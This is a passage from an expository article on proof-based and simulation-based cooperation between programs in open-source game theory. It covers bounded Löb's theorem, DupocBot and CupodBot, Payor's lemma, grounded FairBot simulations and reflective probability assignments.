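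The theorems also do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate. Mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, and the model assumes that the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and can search without limit. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether the results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They think the theorems show that this form of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

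### Machine-checked versions

*Löb's Theorem*, a 2016 paper by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, formalizes FairBot in the proof assistant Agda. It represents a program as a function that takes the source code of both players and returns a proposition that is true if the program cooperates. An appendix proves in a simpler setting that FairBot cooperates with itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* formalizes programs with limited proof searches. It reports that in 2026 Berns formalized the 2014 paper's modal agents in Lean.

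*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, also from 2026, covers nine programs with limited searches. They form 45 pairings, counting each program against itself, and an automated system proved the outcome theorems for 40 of these without human help. The paper uses the verified outcomes to list the game's equilibria and finds many cooperative ones. Cooperation is therefore clearly possible in this model, but players still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

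### Why Löb's theorem helps here

The equation for two identical FairBots, p ↔ □p, also makes the five-and-ten agent take the $5. In both cases, a proof that the agent will do something causes the agent to do it, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. FairBot does well because its designer made the proof trigger cooperation, which benefits both players. The program that defects when it finds a proof of defection satisfies the same equation, with p standing for mutual defection.

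The five-and-ten agent also differs from FairBot in acting on a conditional about the $10 bill, which it makes vacuously true by not taking the bill. FairBot acts on the plain statement that its opponent cooperates, which cannot be vacuously true. But FairBot never considers what would happen if it defected, so it misses the chance to exploit CooperateBot.

The parent that could not approve its successor needed □p → p for statements p about safety. A proof that an act is safe does not make it safe, so PA can prove this implication only if it can prove directly that the act is safe. The FairBots, however, cooperate if there is a proof that they will, and PA can verify this from their code. FairBot also acts on its proofs without proving that PA is sound. PA's soundness matters only to someone who wants to show that FairBot is safe.

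The Löbian obstacle returns when a program has to prove that another program is safe from exploitation. PA cannot prove even that FairBot is safe against DefectBot, because that is equivalent to the consistency of PA. PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 to judge programs that search for proofs in PA, just as a parent with a stronger theory can approve a successor with a weaker one. The same limit applies in both cases, because whatever system PrudentBot uses is too weak to judge WaitFairBot with a large enough K.

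## What changes when proofs must be short

DupocBot(k), the version of FairBot that checks only proofs of at most k symbols, always halts. We cannot infer what two copies of DupocBot(k) do from the argument that two FairBots cooperate.

Let p(k) be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". FairBot cooperates if there is any proof of cooperation, however long, so PA proves □p → p for FairBot. A proof of more than k symbols has no effect on DupocBot(k), so its code supports only the weaker claim □ₖp(k) → p(k). Löb's theorem also gives no information about the length of the proof whose existence it guarantees, so that proof may be too long for DupocBot(k) to use.

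We can't fix this by simply replacing □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem. For any fixed k, there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so PA can settle whether any of them is a proof of p. If one is, PA proves p, and if none is, PA proves ¬□ₖp. Either way, PA proves □ₖp → p, even when p is a contradiction. If a proof of □ₖp → p always guaranteed a proof of p, PA would therefore be inconsistent.

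### The bounded theorem

Critch (2016) found a version that works, later published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). A blog post on the result, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, explains why a written proof mattered: some results are hard to write up because they are false. In the form needed here, the theorem reads:

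The **bounded Löb theorem** concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for all k above some number, that □ₖp(k) → p(k). Then, for all k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

The system has to prove the implication for all large k in a single proof. This excludes the counterexample above, because if p(k) is a contradiction, such a proof would amount to a proof of consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

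The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It relies on a number k taking only about log k symbols to write in binary. A billion takes 30 digits. Let m be (log k)², which is more than log k but far less than k when k is large.

1. The diagonal lemma, in a version with a parameter, gives a sentence S(k) equivalent to □ₘS(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most m symbols. By step 1, "□ₘS(k) → p(k)" has a proof that is only slightly longer.
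3. The system can also check the proof of S(k) and so prove □ₘS(k). Joining this to the proof from step 2 gives a proof of p(k).
4. If k is large enough, the joined proof has at most k symbols, so by the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 establish □ₘS(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to S(k). The system has now proved S(k) for all large k, in one proof of some fixed length.
6. Applying this general result to a particular k adds about log k symbols. For large k, the total is less than m, so □ₘS(k) is true, and p(k) follows from step 5.
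7. The system can carry out step 6 for all large k at once too. A proof of p(k) for a particular k therefore needs a fixed number of symbols plus about log k, which is less than k when k is large.

The limit m must exceed log k by enough for step 6, but it must also be small enough that checking a proof of m symbols takes fewer than k symbols in step 4. This checking is the bounded counterpart of the derivability condition D3, and whether the argument works depends on how many symbols it takes. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell assume that this number grows at most linearly, meaning that the system can verify a proof of n symbols in at most some constant times n symbols.

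### Halting programs that cooperate

The theorem applies to two copies of DupocBot(k). If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both searches find it and both programs cooperate. The same reasoning works for every k, so the system can prove this implication in general. The two copies therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

CupodBot(k), the mirror image of DupocBot(k), defects only if it proves within k characters that its opponent defects. Two copies defect against each other when k is large, as they do when proof length is unlimited, but they may not when k is small. CupodBot(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell estimate that a billion characters would be plenty.

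The two programs don't need the same limit. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, versions with limits of m and n symbols cooperate whenever m and n both exceed some threshold, as long as each search gets a small extra allowance for the size of its input. Some such allowance is necessary because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence must mention the opponent. Critch's cooperation theorem also covers opponents that work differently. Roughly, DupocBot(k) cooperates with any program that always cooperates when its opponent's cooperation is easy enough to verify.

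The result also holds for programs that choose at random. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. When two such programs play each other, both searches succeed for large k. If q is 90%, they reach mutual cooperation at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

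Searching for a proof by trying all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order, and a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that a practical version could run on an ordinary computer.

### A concrete proof system

The 2022 results hold for any proof system that meets a list of efficiency assumptions. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues define a specific system and prove the properties they need. Their system adds two constants to PA, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

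For this system, a theorem replaces the assumption of linear growth by showing that the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of n symbols grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k. But k may have to be very large. If we ignore constants and assume that verification takes n¹⁶ symbols, checking a proof of (log₂ k)² symbols takes (log₂ k)³² symbols, which stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The true threshold may be much lower, since n¹⁶ is an upper bound and a different choice of m would reduce the figure.

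Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in about 159,000 lines of Lean over two months. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and language-model agents wrote most of the code. Lean checks every proof, so to trust the results, a reader needs to examine only the ten basic definitions and the theorem statements. About 96,000 of the lines establish the bound on how much work checking requires, even though informal accounts treat this bound as a routine assumption.

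### DupocBot against CupodBot

The bounded Löb theorem does not determine the outcome of every match. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured, but could not prove, that when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Neither program's search is self-fulfilling. A proof that CupodBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, but this gives CupodBot no reason to cooperate.

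Symmetry suggests an incomplete argument for the conjecture. The programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot should defect and the other program should cooperate. However, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof system. If cooperation has the code 0 and defection the code 1, a proof about defection might be a few symbols longer than the matching proof about cooperation. One program's proof search could then succeed while the other's narrowly fails.

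The two constants in Duclaux and colleagues' system close this gap. Exchanging them throughout any proof gives a proof of the mirrored sentence with the same number of symbols. Every axiom remains an axiom, because the axioms of PA don't mention the constants and the added axiom appears in both orders. Every step remains valid because the logical rules treat all constants alike.

Sentences refer to programs by code numbers, which don't change when the constants are exchanged, so the mirrored sentence would still be about the original programs. Duclaux and colleagues solve this problem by naming each program with an expression that contains the two constants. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of DupocBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k).

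1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. These sentences are mirror images, so either both have proofs of at most k symbols or neither has.
3. If both had such proofs, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot's proof would show that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true sentences.
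4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. The versions with no limit on proof length have the same outcome, which we can find with the level-by-level method for modal agents. At level 0, FairBot cooperates and its mirror image defects. From level 1 on, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

CupodBot does cooperate, so the sentence DupocBot tried to prove is true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols. CupodBot cooperates only because its search fails. To predict this, DupocBot would have to prove that a search as long as its own finds nothing.

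### Why a failed search can be hard to certify

One might expect such failures to be easy to prove, since a search through finitely many strings is a finite calculation. Duclaux and colleagues show with a short program that this cannot always be done within the same limit:

```
AntiBot(X):
    if some proof of at most k symbols shows that
        AntiBot defects against AntiBot, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
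```

No proof of at most k symbols shows that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. If one existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate with its copy, so the proof would have established something false, which is impossible in a sound system. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. Since this defection has no proof of at most k symbols, the failure of a search through proofs of up to k symbols, together with the resulting action, cannot always be proved within k symbols.

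If p is the sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot", AntiBot's equation is p ↔ ¬□ₖp. This is a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, roughly "This sentence has no proof of at most k symbols". Unlike Gödel's sentence, it can be proved in the system by checking every string of at most k symbols, but that proof is longer than k symbols.

AntiBot shows that proving a search fails can take more symbols than the search's own limit. It does not show how many more, or that this happens in ordinary matches. Both questions are related to consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove Con(n) for all n at once. It can prove Con(n) for each particular n by going through all the cases, but a cleverer proof might be much shorter. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof has length at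 least nᵉ, for some fixed e greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether a proof of about n symbols exists the bounded consistency problem, and to their knowledge it is open.

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot(k), it finds nothing and cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove this within k symbols. But if a contradiction had a short enough proof, every short sentence would have a proof of at most k symbols, including the false sentence that DupocBot(k) is CupodBot(k), and CupodTrollBot would defect. So any proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates can be extended by a few lines to prove Con(n), for n just below k, which says that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. If DupocBot's search succeeded, the system would therefore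 prove Con(n) in only slightly more than k symbols. Nobody knows whether it can, so DupocBot's move is also unknown.

Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairings, including each program against itself. They determine the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem in the way just described. For each of these, they prove what happens if the required proof fits within the limit and what happens if it does not. All nine involve DupocBot or CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

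The same problem affects a bounded version of PrudentBot. The unlimited PrudentBot uses the stronger system PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, all searches use the same system, so the bounded version has to prove within k symbols that its opponent's search fails. If it can, it cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot; otherwise it defects against both.

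The difficulty arises partly because the programs in each match share a single limit, k, on the length of proofs they can search. If DupocBot could search proofs much longer than those CupodTrollBot searches, it could check case by case that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and would then cooperate. When both programs search equally far, a proof of that failure may be too long for DupocBot to find. Such a proof has to exclude every proof the search might have found, and no general proof does this for all k, because it would prove consistency. Self-fulfilling claims have shorter proofs. Two copies of DupocBot can use one general proof that covers every large k, and applying it to their own k adds only about log k symbols. This difference puts programs that cooperate by default, such as CupodBot, at a disadvantage, because an opponent that requires proof may be unable to verify that they will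 cooperate.

### How large must k be?

The bounded Löb theorem establishes that a threshold for k exists but does not give its value. Some of Duclaux and colleagues' results, such as the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot, hold for every k because they depend only on soundness and symmetry. For two copies of DupocBot(k), the researchers prove cooperation only for sufficiently large k. Even for DupocBot against CooperateBot, they show that a short enough proof exists without writing one down.

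In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of such questions for mathematicians, Levine (2026) states the problem for Löb's theorem in general. Given a proof of □p → p with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of p need, in terms of k and the length of p? In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, most of the extra length should come from the step that turns a proof of S into a proof of □S, which again involves checking a proof inside the system. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants in one standard system, and for a specific number above which two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate.

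In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell asked for a more general tool, a bounded counterpart of the logic GL that tracks the length of every proof. With it, the existing program for calculating matches between modal agents could also report how long each search has to be. Levine suggests starting by running bounded searches in a weak proof system for two simple programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with their length.

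## Cooperation reached without Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem uses condition D3 and a sentence S, "if this sentence is provable, then p". S is hard to relate to the programs. James Payor found a lemma whose proof needs neither D3 nor S, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses it to prove that a group of agents cooperates.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

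| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | from 1 by D1 and D2 |
| 3 | □x → x | from 2 and the assumption |
| 4 | □(□x → x) | from 3 by D1 |
| 5 | x | from 4 and the assumption |

Line 3 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so applying the theorem would prove x immediately. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption a second time, so it needs no self-referential sentence. Critch estimates that a cooperation proof takes about 6 lines this way, compared with about 18 when it includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

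The lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does, since its assumption implies line 3, which is what Löb's theorem assumes. The extra strength makes a difference if we read □p as simply p. D1, D2 and D3 all remain correct under this reading, but □p → p becomes p → p, which holds even when p is false. Löb's theorem therefore fails, so D1 to D3 alone cannot prove it. Payor's assumption becomes (x → x) → x, which holds only when x is true, so the lemma still holds. Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic whose box obeys D1 and D2.

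The difference disappears within PA, because PA proves the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) → □x. This is the converse of line 2, so □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent. Payor's lemma is therefore another way to prove results that already follow from Löb's theorem.

### Programs that fit the lemma

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. The corresponding program for Payor's lemma looks for a proof of a conditional:

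```
PayorBot(X):
    if PA proves "if PA proves that PayorBot cooperates with X,
        then X cooperates with PayorBot", cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

Payor's idea was for a program to work out what its opponent will do, assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes. This stops the regress after one step. Take two such programs, possibly with different code. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. Then A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A).

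1. A implies "if □B, then A", so PA proves □A → □(□B → A).
2. The second program cooperates if □(□B → A) is true, so PA proves □A → B.
3. This is the conditional the first program looks for, so the first program cooperates. Exchanging the two programs shows that the second does too.

If the programs are identical, both equations become x ↔ □(□x → x), and the lemma applies directly.

Critch's theorem covers three agents, each with its own proof system extending PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that all three systems prove E. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. Together these rules give the lemma's assumption with E for x, so everyone cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also by Critch, interprets □E → E as the group's trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The agents cooperate because they have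 verified that the group is trustworthy. Critch notes that FairBot-like rules also work for three agents, but the proof then has to follow what each agent thinks about what the others think.

PayorBot avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem because it cannot prove its conditional, "if □A, then B", by disproving □A. If the program defects, □A is false, so the conditional is true whatever the opponent does. One reader of Critch's post worried that such agents would cooperate after proving that no argument for cooperation exists. That would require PA to prove ¬□A, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

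Payor also showed that PayorBot cannot be exploited if PA is sound. If PayorBot cooperates, PA proves □A → B. By D3, PA also proves that the program found this proof, so it proves A, then □A, and hence B. Conversely, if PA proves B, it proves the conditional. This gives A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. The two programs' rules are therefore equivalent in PA, but the programs differ in how they are written and in how easily one can prove that they cooperate. Payor still prefers the new version, because Payor thinks an agent should cooperate by seeing that mutual cooperation is possible and choosing it, and that the Löbian proof models this poorly. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) presents five closely related designs.

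The protection against vacuous proofs is weaker when proofs have a length limit, because PA can prove by exhaustive checking that no proof of at most k symbols exists. Payor suggests a program that tries longer and longer proofs. At length i, it assumes only that its own cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols, where C is a constant. Payor expects two such programs to cooperate if their limits are large enough, but only sketches the argument. The sketch assumes that once the program has found its proof, showing that it cooperates takes only C more symbols. The known polynomial bound for a concrete proof system is much weaker.

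### Replacing proof with high probability

The lemma may also apply to agents that act on probabilities. If □p means "the agent gives p at least 90%", D2 fails, since an agent that gives 90% to both p and p → q may give q only 80%. But line 2 uses D2 only when PA has already proved p → q, and then q is at least as probable as p. The five lines therefore still work if PA can verify that the agent gives every theorem at least 90%, even though Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of box.

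In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) sees this as a possible remedy for the fragility of Löbian cooperation, where a small difference between two agents' proof systems can decide whether they cooperate. Intuitively, an agent's choice of system should not matter if the agent is confident that both are sound. However, Critch's rule applies only to games where cooperation has already been defined, and Demski has not found a general decision procedure to replace it. Kumar argued that the lemma supports group cooperation under probabilistic guarantees, but added in 2024 that the post's framing was "somewhat confused".

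### The conjecture about Löb's theorem itself

Payor's lemma does not answer an older question about whether Löb's theorem can do without the sentence S. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that it can, if the entire proof refers to itself:

1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

They compare it to a document signed by two institutions that have inspected each other's policies and staff. The document states that, together with the inspection records, it makes the two institutions' cooperation evident. Anyone at either institution who reads it can tell that the other will cooperate, and each institution's policy is to cooperate once it knows this. The document is circular, and it isn't a contract because it only triggers policies that both institutions already have. Critch returned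 to the problem in *Open technical problem*, hoping for a proof that was easier for people to understand.

The difficulty is in the first line. A proof that checked each of its own steps would also have to check those checks, and so would never end. A proof could avoid this the way a quine does, but that uses the construction behind the diagonal lemma, applied to a proof instead of a sentence. In discussion, Critch accepted that the new proof would need much of the usual machinery and might be longer, but valued it for its intuitive appeal.

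Reading □p as p shows that any proof must use some fact about provability beyond D1 to D3. Payor's lemma cannot supply that fact, because deriving its hypothesis from Löb's requires □(□x → x) → □x, which is Löb's theorem again. The conjecture appears to remain open, partly because it includes no precise criterion for avoiding the fixed point.

### Running the opponent

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program now called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

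```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, run X against GroundedFairBot and copy its action
```

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of runs needed for one player's decision is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε at 5%, the chain averages 20 runs, or 19 levels of simulation below the first. The chance of needing more than 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, and the chance that the chain never ends is 0. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run copies that result, so both players cooperate with probability 1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

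Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs used earlier, DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 5%. If ε is at most 1/2, this average is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and two copies of the program form a program equilibrium.

Simulating and proving programs can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves this for several pairs, ignoring limits on proof length. When DupocBot meets the simulator, a proof that the simulator cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, and the simulator would then copy it. The simulator therefore cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem that cooperation is provable. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This implication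 follows directly from the simulator's code, so CIMCIC can prove it without Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because the simulator defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. PrudentBot cooperates with the simulator if it requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε.

### Which outcomes simulation can reach

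With three players, Oesterheld's program may keep starting simulations forever. If each run simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by fixing the depth of simulation in advance. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, with some of the initial numbers removed so that the simulated copies have smaller counts. The programs then halt with probability 1. For small ε, their expected running time is still infinite because the same simulations recur many times, but storing and reusing the results makes it finite.

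The counts act like rounds of a repeated game, so a program can see what every player did in earlier rounds and punish a defector. If all programs receive the same random sequence, they can reach nearly every outcome that equilibria of the repeated game can. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any average payoffs the players could obtain by coordinating their actions, some equilibrium achieves them, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could force on it. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. Tennenholtz proved one for program equilibrium using programs that compare source code, as CliqueBot does.

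Without shared randomness, simulation cannot match Tennenholtz's result. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects, it gets 14 unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout another pirate's simulations. Each of the other pirates then sees it defect in all of their simulations or in none. Because they use separate random numbers, they both see it defect and hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The other 7/16 of the time, pirate 1 gets an average of 13, since it gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates. Its expected payoff is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others punish it by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, it still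 gets about 10.66, so these programs cannot sustain full cooperation.

A folk theorem holds without shared randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. In one such game, a defector gains 5 directly, but loses 3 if a second player stops cooperating and 3 more if a third player punishes it. Each of these two players detects the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so the defector's expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε), and defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/6. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues show that no simulation-based programs of the kind they study can achieve the full folk theorem without shared randomness. Exactly which equilibria such programs can reach is an open question.

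### The self-reference that remains

Both approaches still use self-referential programs. PayorBot's code refers to PayorBot's own provable cooperation, so the sentence x in x ↔ □(□x → x) is a fixed point, though Payor's proof avoids constructing a second one. The grounded FairBot passes its own source code to its opponent. But it does not refer to provability, so neither Löb's theorem nor Gödel's limits apply when two grounded FairBots play each other. They actually run nested simulations of each other until a random choice ends the regress.

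### Proofs or simulations

The main practical argument for simulation is that a player only has to be able to run its opponent. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation also treats two programs the same if they behave the same, and the players don't have to agree on a proof system. But the opponent has to halt when simulated, so Cooper and colleagues restrict which programs the players may submit, to exclude those that deliberately run forever.

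A grounded simulator runs a small risk of being exploited in every match, while a sound proof-searching program is never exploited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* calls simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation proves what the simulated program does. But a proof can also establish the outcome when plain mutual simulation would never finish, as when FairBot plays itself.

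Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that a proof search can take even less if it first tries statements that would resolve the programs' reasoning about each other, such as the statement that both cooperate. This works only if the opponent's code is clear enough for a short proof. Programs that reward only verifiable cooperation give other designers a reason to write clear code, while a simulator rewards cooperation even from an opponent whose code nobody can analyse.

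## Probabilities for statements about those same probabilities

FairBot needs a proof before it cooperates, and a simulating program needs to run its opponent. An agent without time to do either may still have good reason to expect cooperation. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about the program's action before any proof is available. This is logical uncertainty, since the program's output is a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet worked out.

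Suppose an agent assigns a probability P(s) to every sentence s of arithmetic. If the language can also describe P, some of these sentences will be about P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", or roughly "this sentence has probability below one half". Suppose also that P assigns probability 1 to every true statement about its own exact values and 0 to every false one.

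- If P(G) is below 1/2, P gives probability 1 to "P(G) < 1/2". This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 1/2 or more, P gives probability 0 to "P(G) < 1/2", so P(G) is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no assignment can give probability 1 to every true statement about its own exact values. The argument is Tarski's, with probability in place of truth. If P took only the values 0 and 1, "P(G) < 1/2" would mean "G is not true", and G would be the liar sentence.

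### The reflection principle

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker requirement that some assignments do meet. MIRI, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The requirement is the **reflection principle**. For every sentence s and all rational numbers a and b,

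if a < P(s) < b, then P("a < P(s) < b") = 1.

P refers to the assignment itself outside the quotation marks, and is a symbol in the language for that assignment inside them. If the probability of a sentence lies in some open interval, however narrow, the principle requires P to assign probability 1 to the statement that it lies there. P need not assign probability 1 to a statement of the exact value.

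If P(G) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and so to G. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and so probability 0 to G. Only P(G) = 1/2 remains. Exact self-knowledge ruled this value out, but the reflection principle allows it. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower interval around 1/2. It can still assign probability 1/2 to P(G) being very slightly below 1/2, which matches the probability it assigns to G. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the 2013 paper, shows that in general a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below p" gets probability p.

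The opposite sentence, "my probability is above one half", is the probabilistic counterpart of Henkin's sentence. Löb's theorem settles Henkin's sentence, but the reflection principle allows this one to have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. No such general version holds for agents that know their probabilities only approximately, as the earlier counterexample with a 90% threshold showed.

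Another approach does not require a single probability for every sentence. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's work on truth and assigns some self-referential sentences only a range, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues keep a single probability for every sentence and drop only the requirement that P be exactly accurate about its own values.

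### Why such an assignment exists

The 2013 paper also requires P to be coherent, meaning that its values come from a probability distribution over complete theories. A complete theory proves or disproves every sentence, without contradiction. To draw a theory at random from this distribution, we go through all sentences in order. Whenever the theory so far leaves a sentence open, we add either the sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that P gives them conditional on what we have already added. P(s) is the chance that the finished theory contains s.

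The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns maps that send each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set. If such a map has a closed graph, a form of continuity explained in step 4, then some point belongs to the subset it is sent to. The proof applies the theorem as follows.

1. The set A contains every coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to the axioms of a base theory such as PA. Each assignment is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence. The average of two coherent assignments is coherent, so A is convex. A limit of coherent assignments is coherent too, and this makes A compact.
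2. The map sends each P in A to f(P), the set of all Q in A that describe P correctly. This means that whenever a < P(s) < b, Q gives probability 1 to "a < P(s) < b".
3. The set f(P) is not empty. We can take any structure in which the base axioms hold, let the symbol P stand for the actual values of P, and let Q give probability 1 to whatever is true there. The set is also convex, because the average of two correct descriptions is a correct description.
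4. The graph is closed. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). If a < P(s) < b, then a < Pₙ(s) < b for all large n, so these Qₙ give probability 1 to "a < P(s) < b". Their limit Q does too, so Q is in f(P).
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P is in f(P). This P describes itself correctly, which is the reflection principle.

Step 4 shows why the principle uses open intervals. Suppose each Qₙ had to assign probability 1 to the exact values of Pₙ, and Pₙ(s) were 1/2 + 1/n. Every Qₙ would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(s) is above 1/2, and so would Q. But the limit P(s) is exactly 1/2, so Q would assign probability 1 to a false statement about P, and the theorem would not apply.

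Diagonalization produces the sentence G, but the assignment P is a fixed point whose existence follows from Kakutani's theorem, a result in topology. The theorem does not show how to find a fixed point, and there may be many.

### What the assignment cannot do

No algorithm can compute such a P, even roughly. P gives probability 1 to every sentence PA proves and 0 to every sentence PA refutes. An algorithm that computed each value to within 1/4 could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do.

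P must also give probability 1 to statements that together describe a number that is not an ordinary one. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "P(K) < 1". If P(K) were below 1, the reflection principle would give "P(K) < 1" probability 1, so P(K) would be 1, a contradiction. P(K) is therefore 1, and "P(K) < 1" has probability 1 because it is equivalent to K. By the reflection principle, "P(K) > 0.9", "P(K) > 0.99" and so on also have probability 1. No ordinary number is below 1 but above all of these bounds. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses K to prove that any coherent P that satisfies the principle gives probability 0 to every set of theories that describe only the ordinary numbers.

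The same sentence limits the probability that P can assign to R, the statement "P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle". We can reason from R as follows.

1. Suppose P(K) is below 1.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(K) < 1".
3. K is provably equivalent to that sentence, so by coherence P(K) is 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. So P(K) is 1, and K is false.

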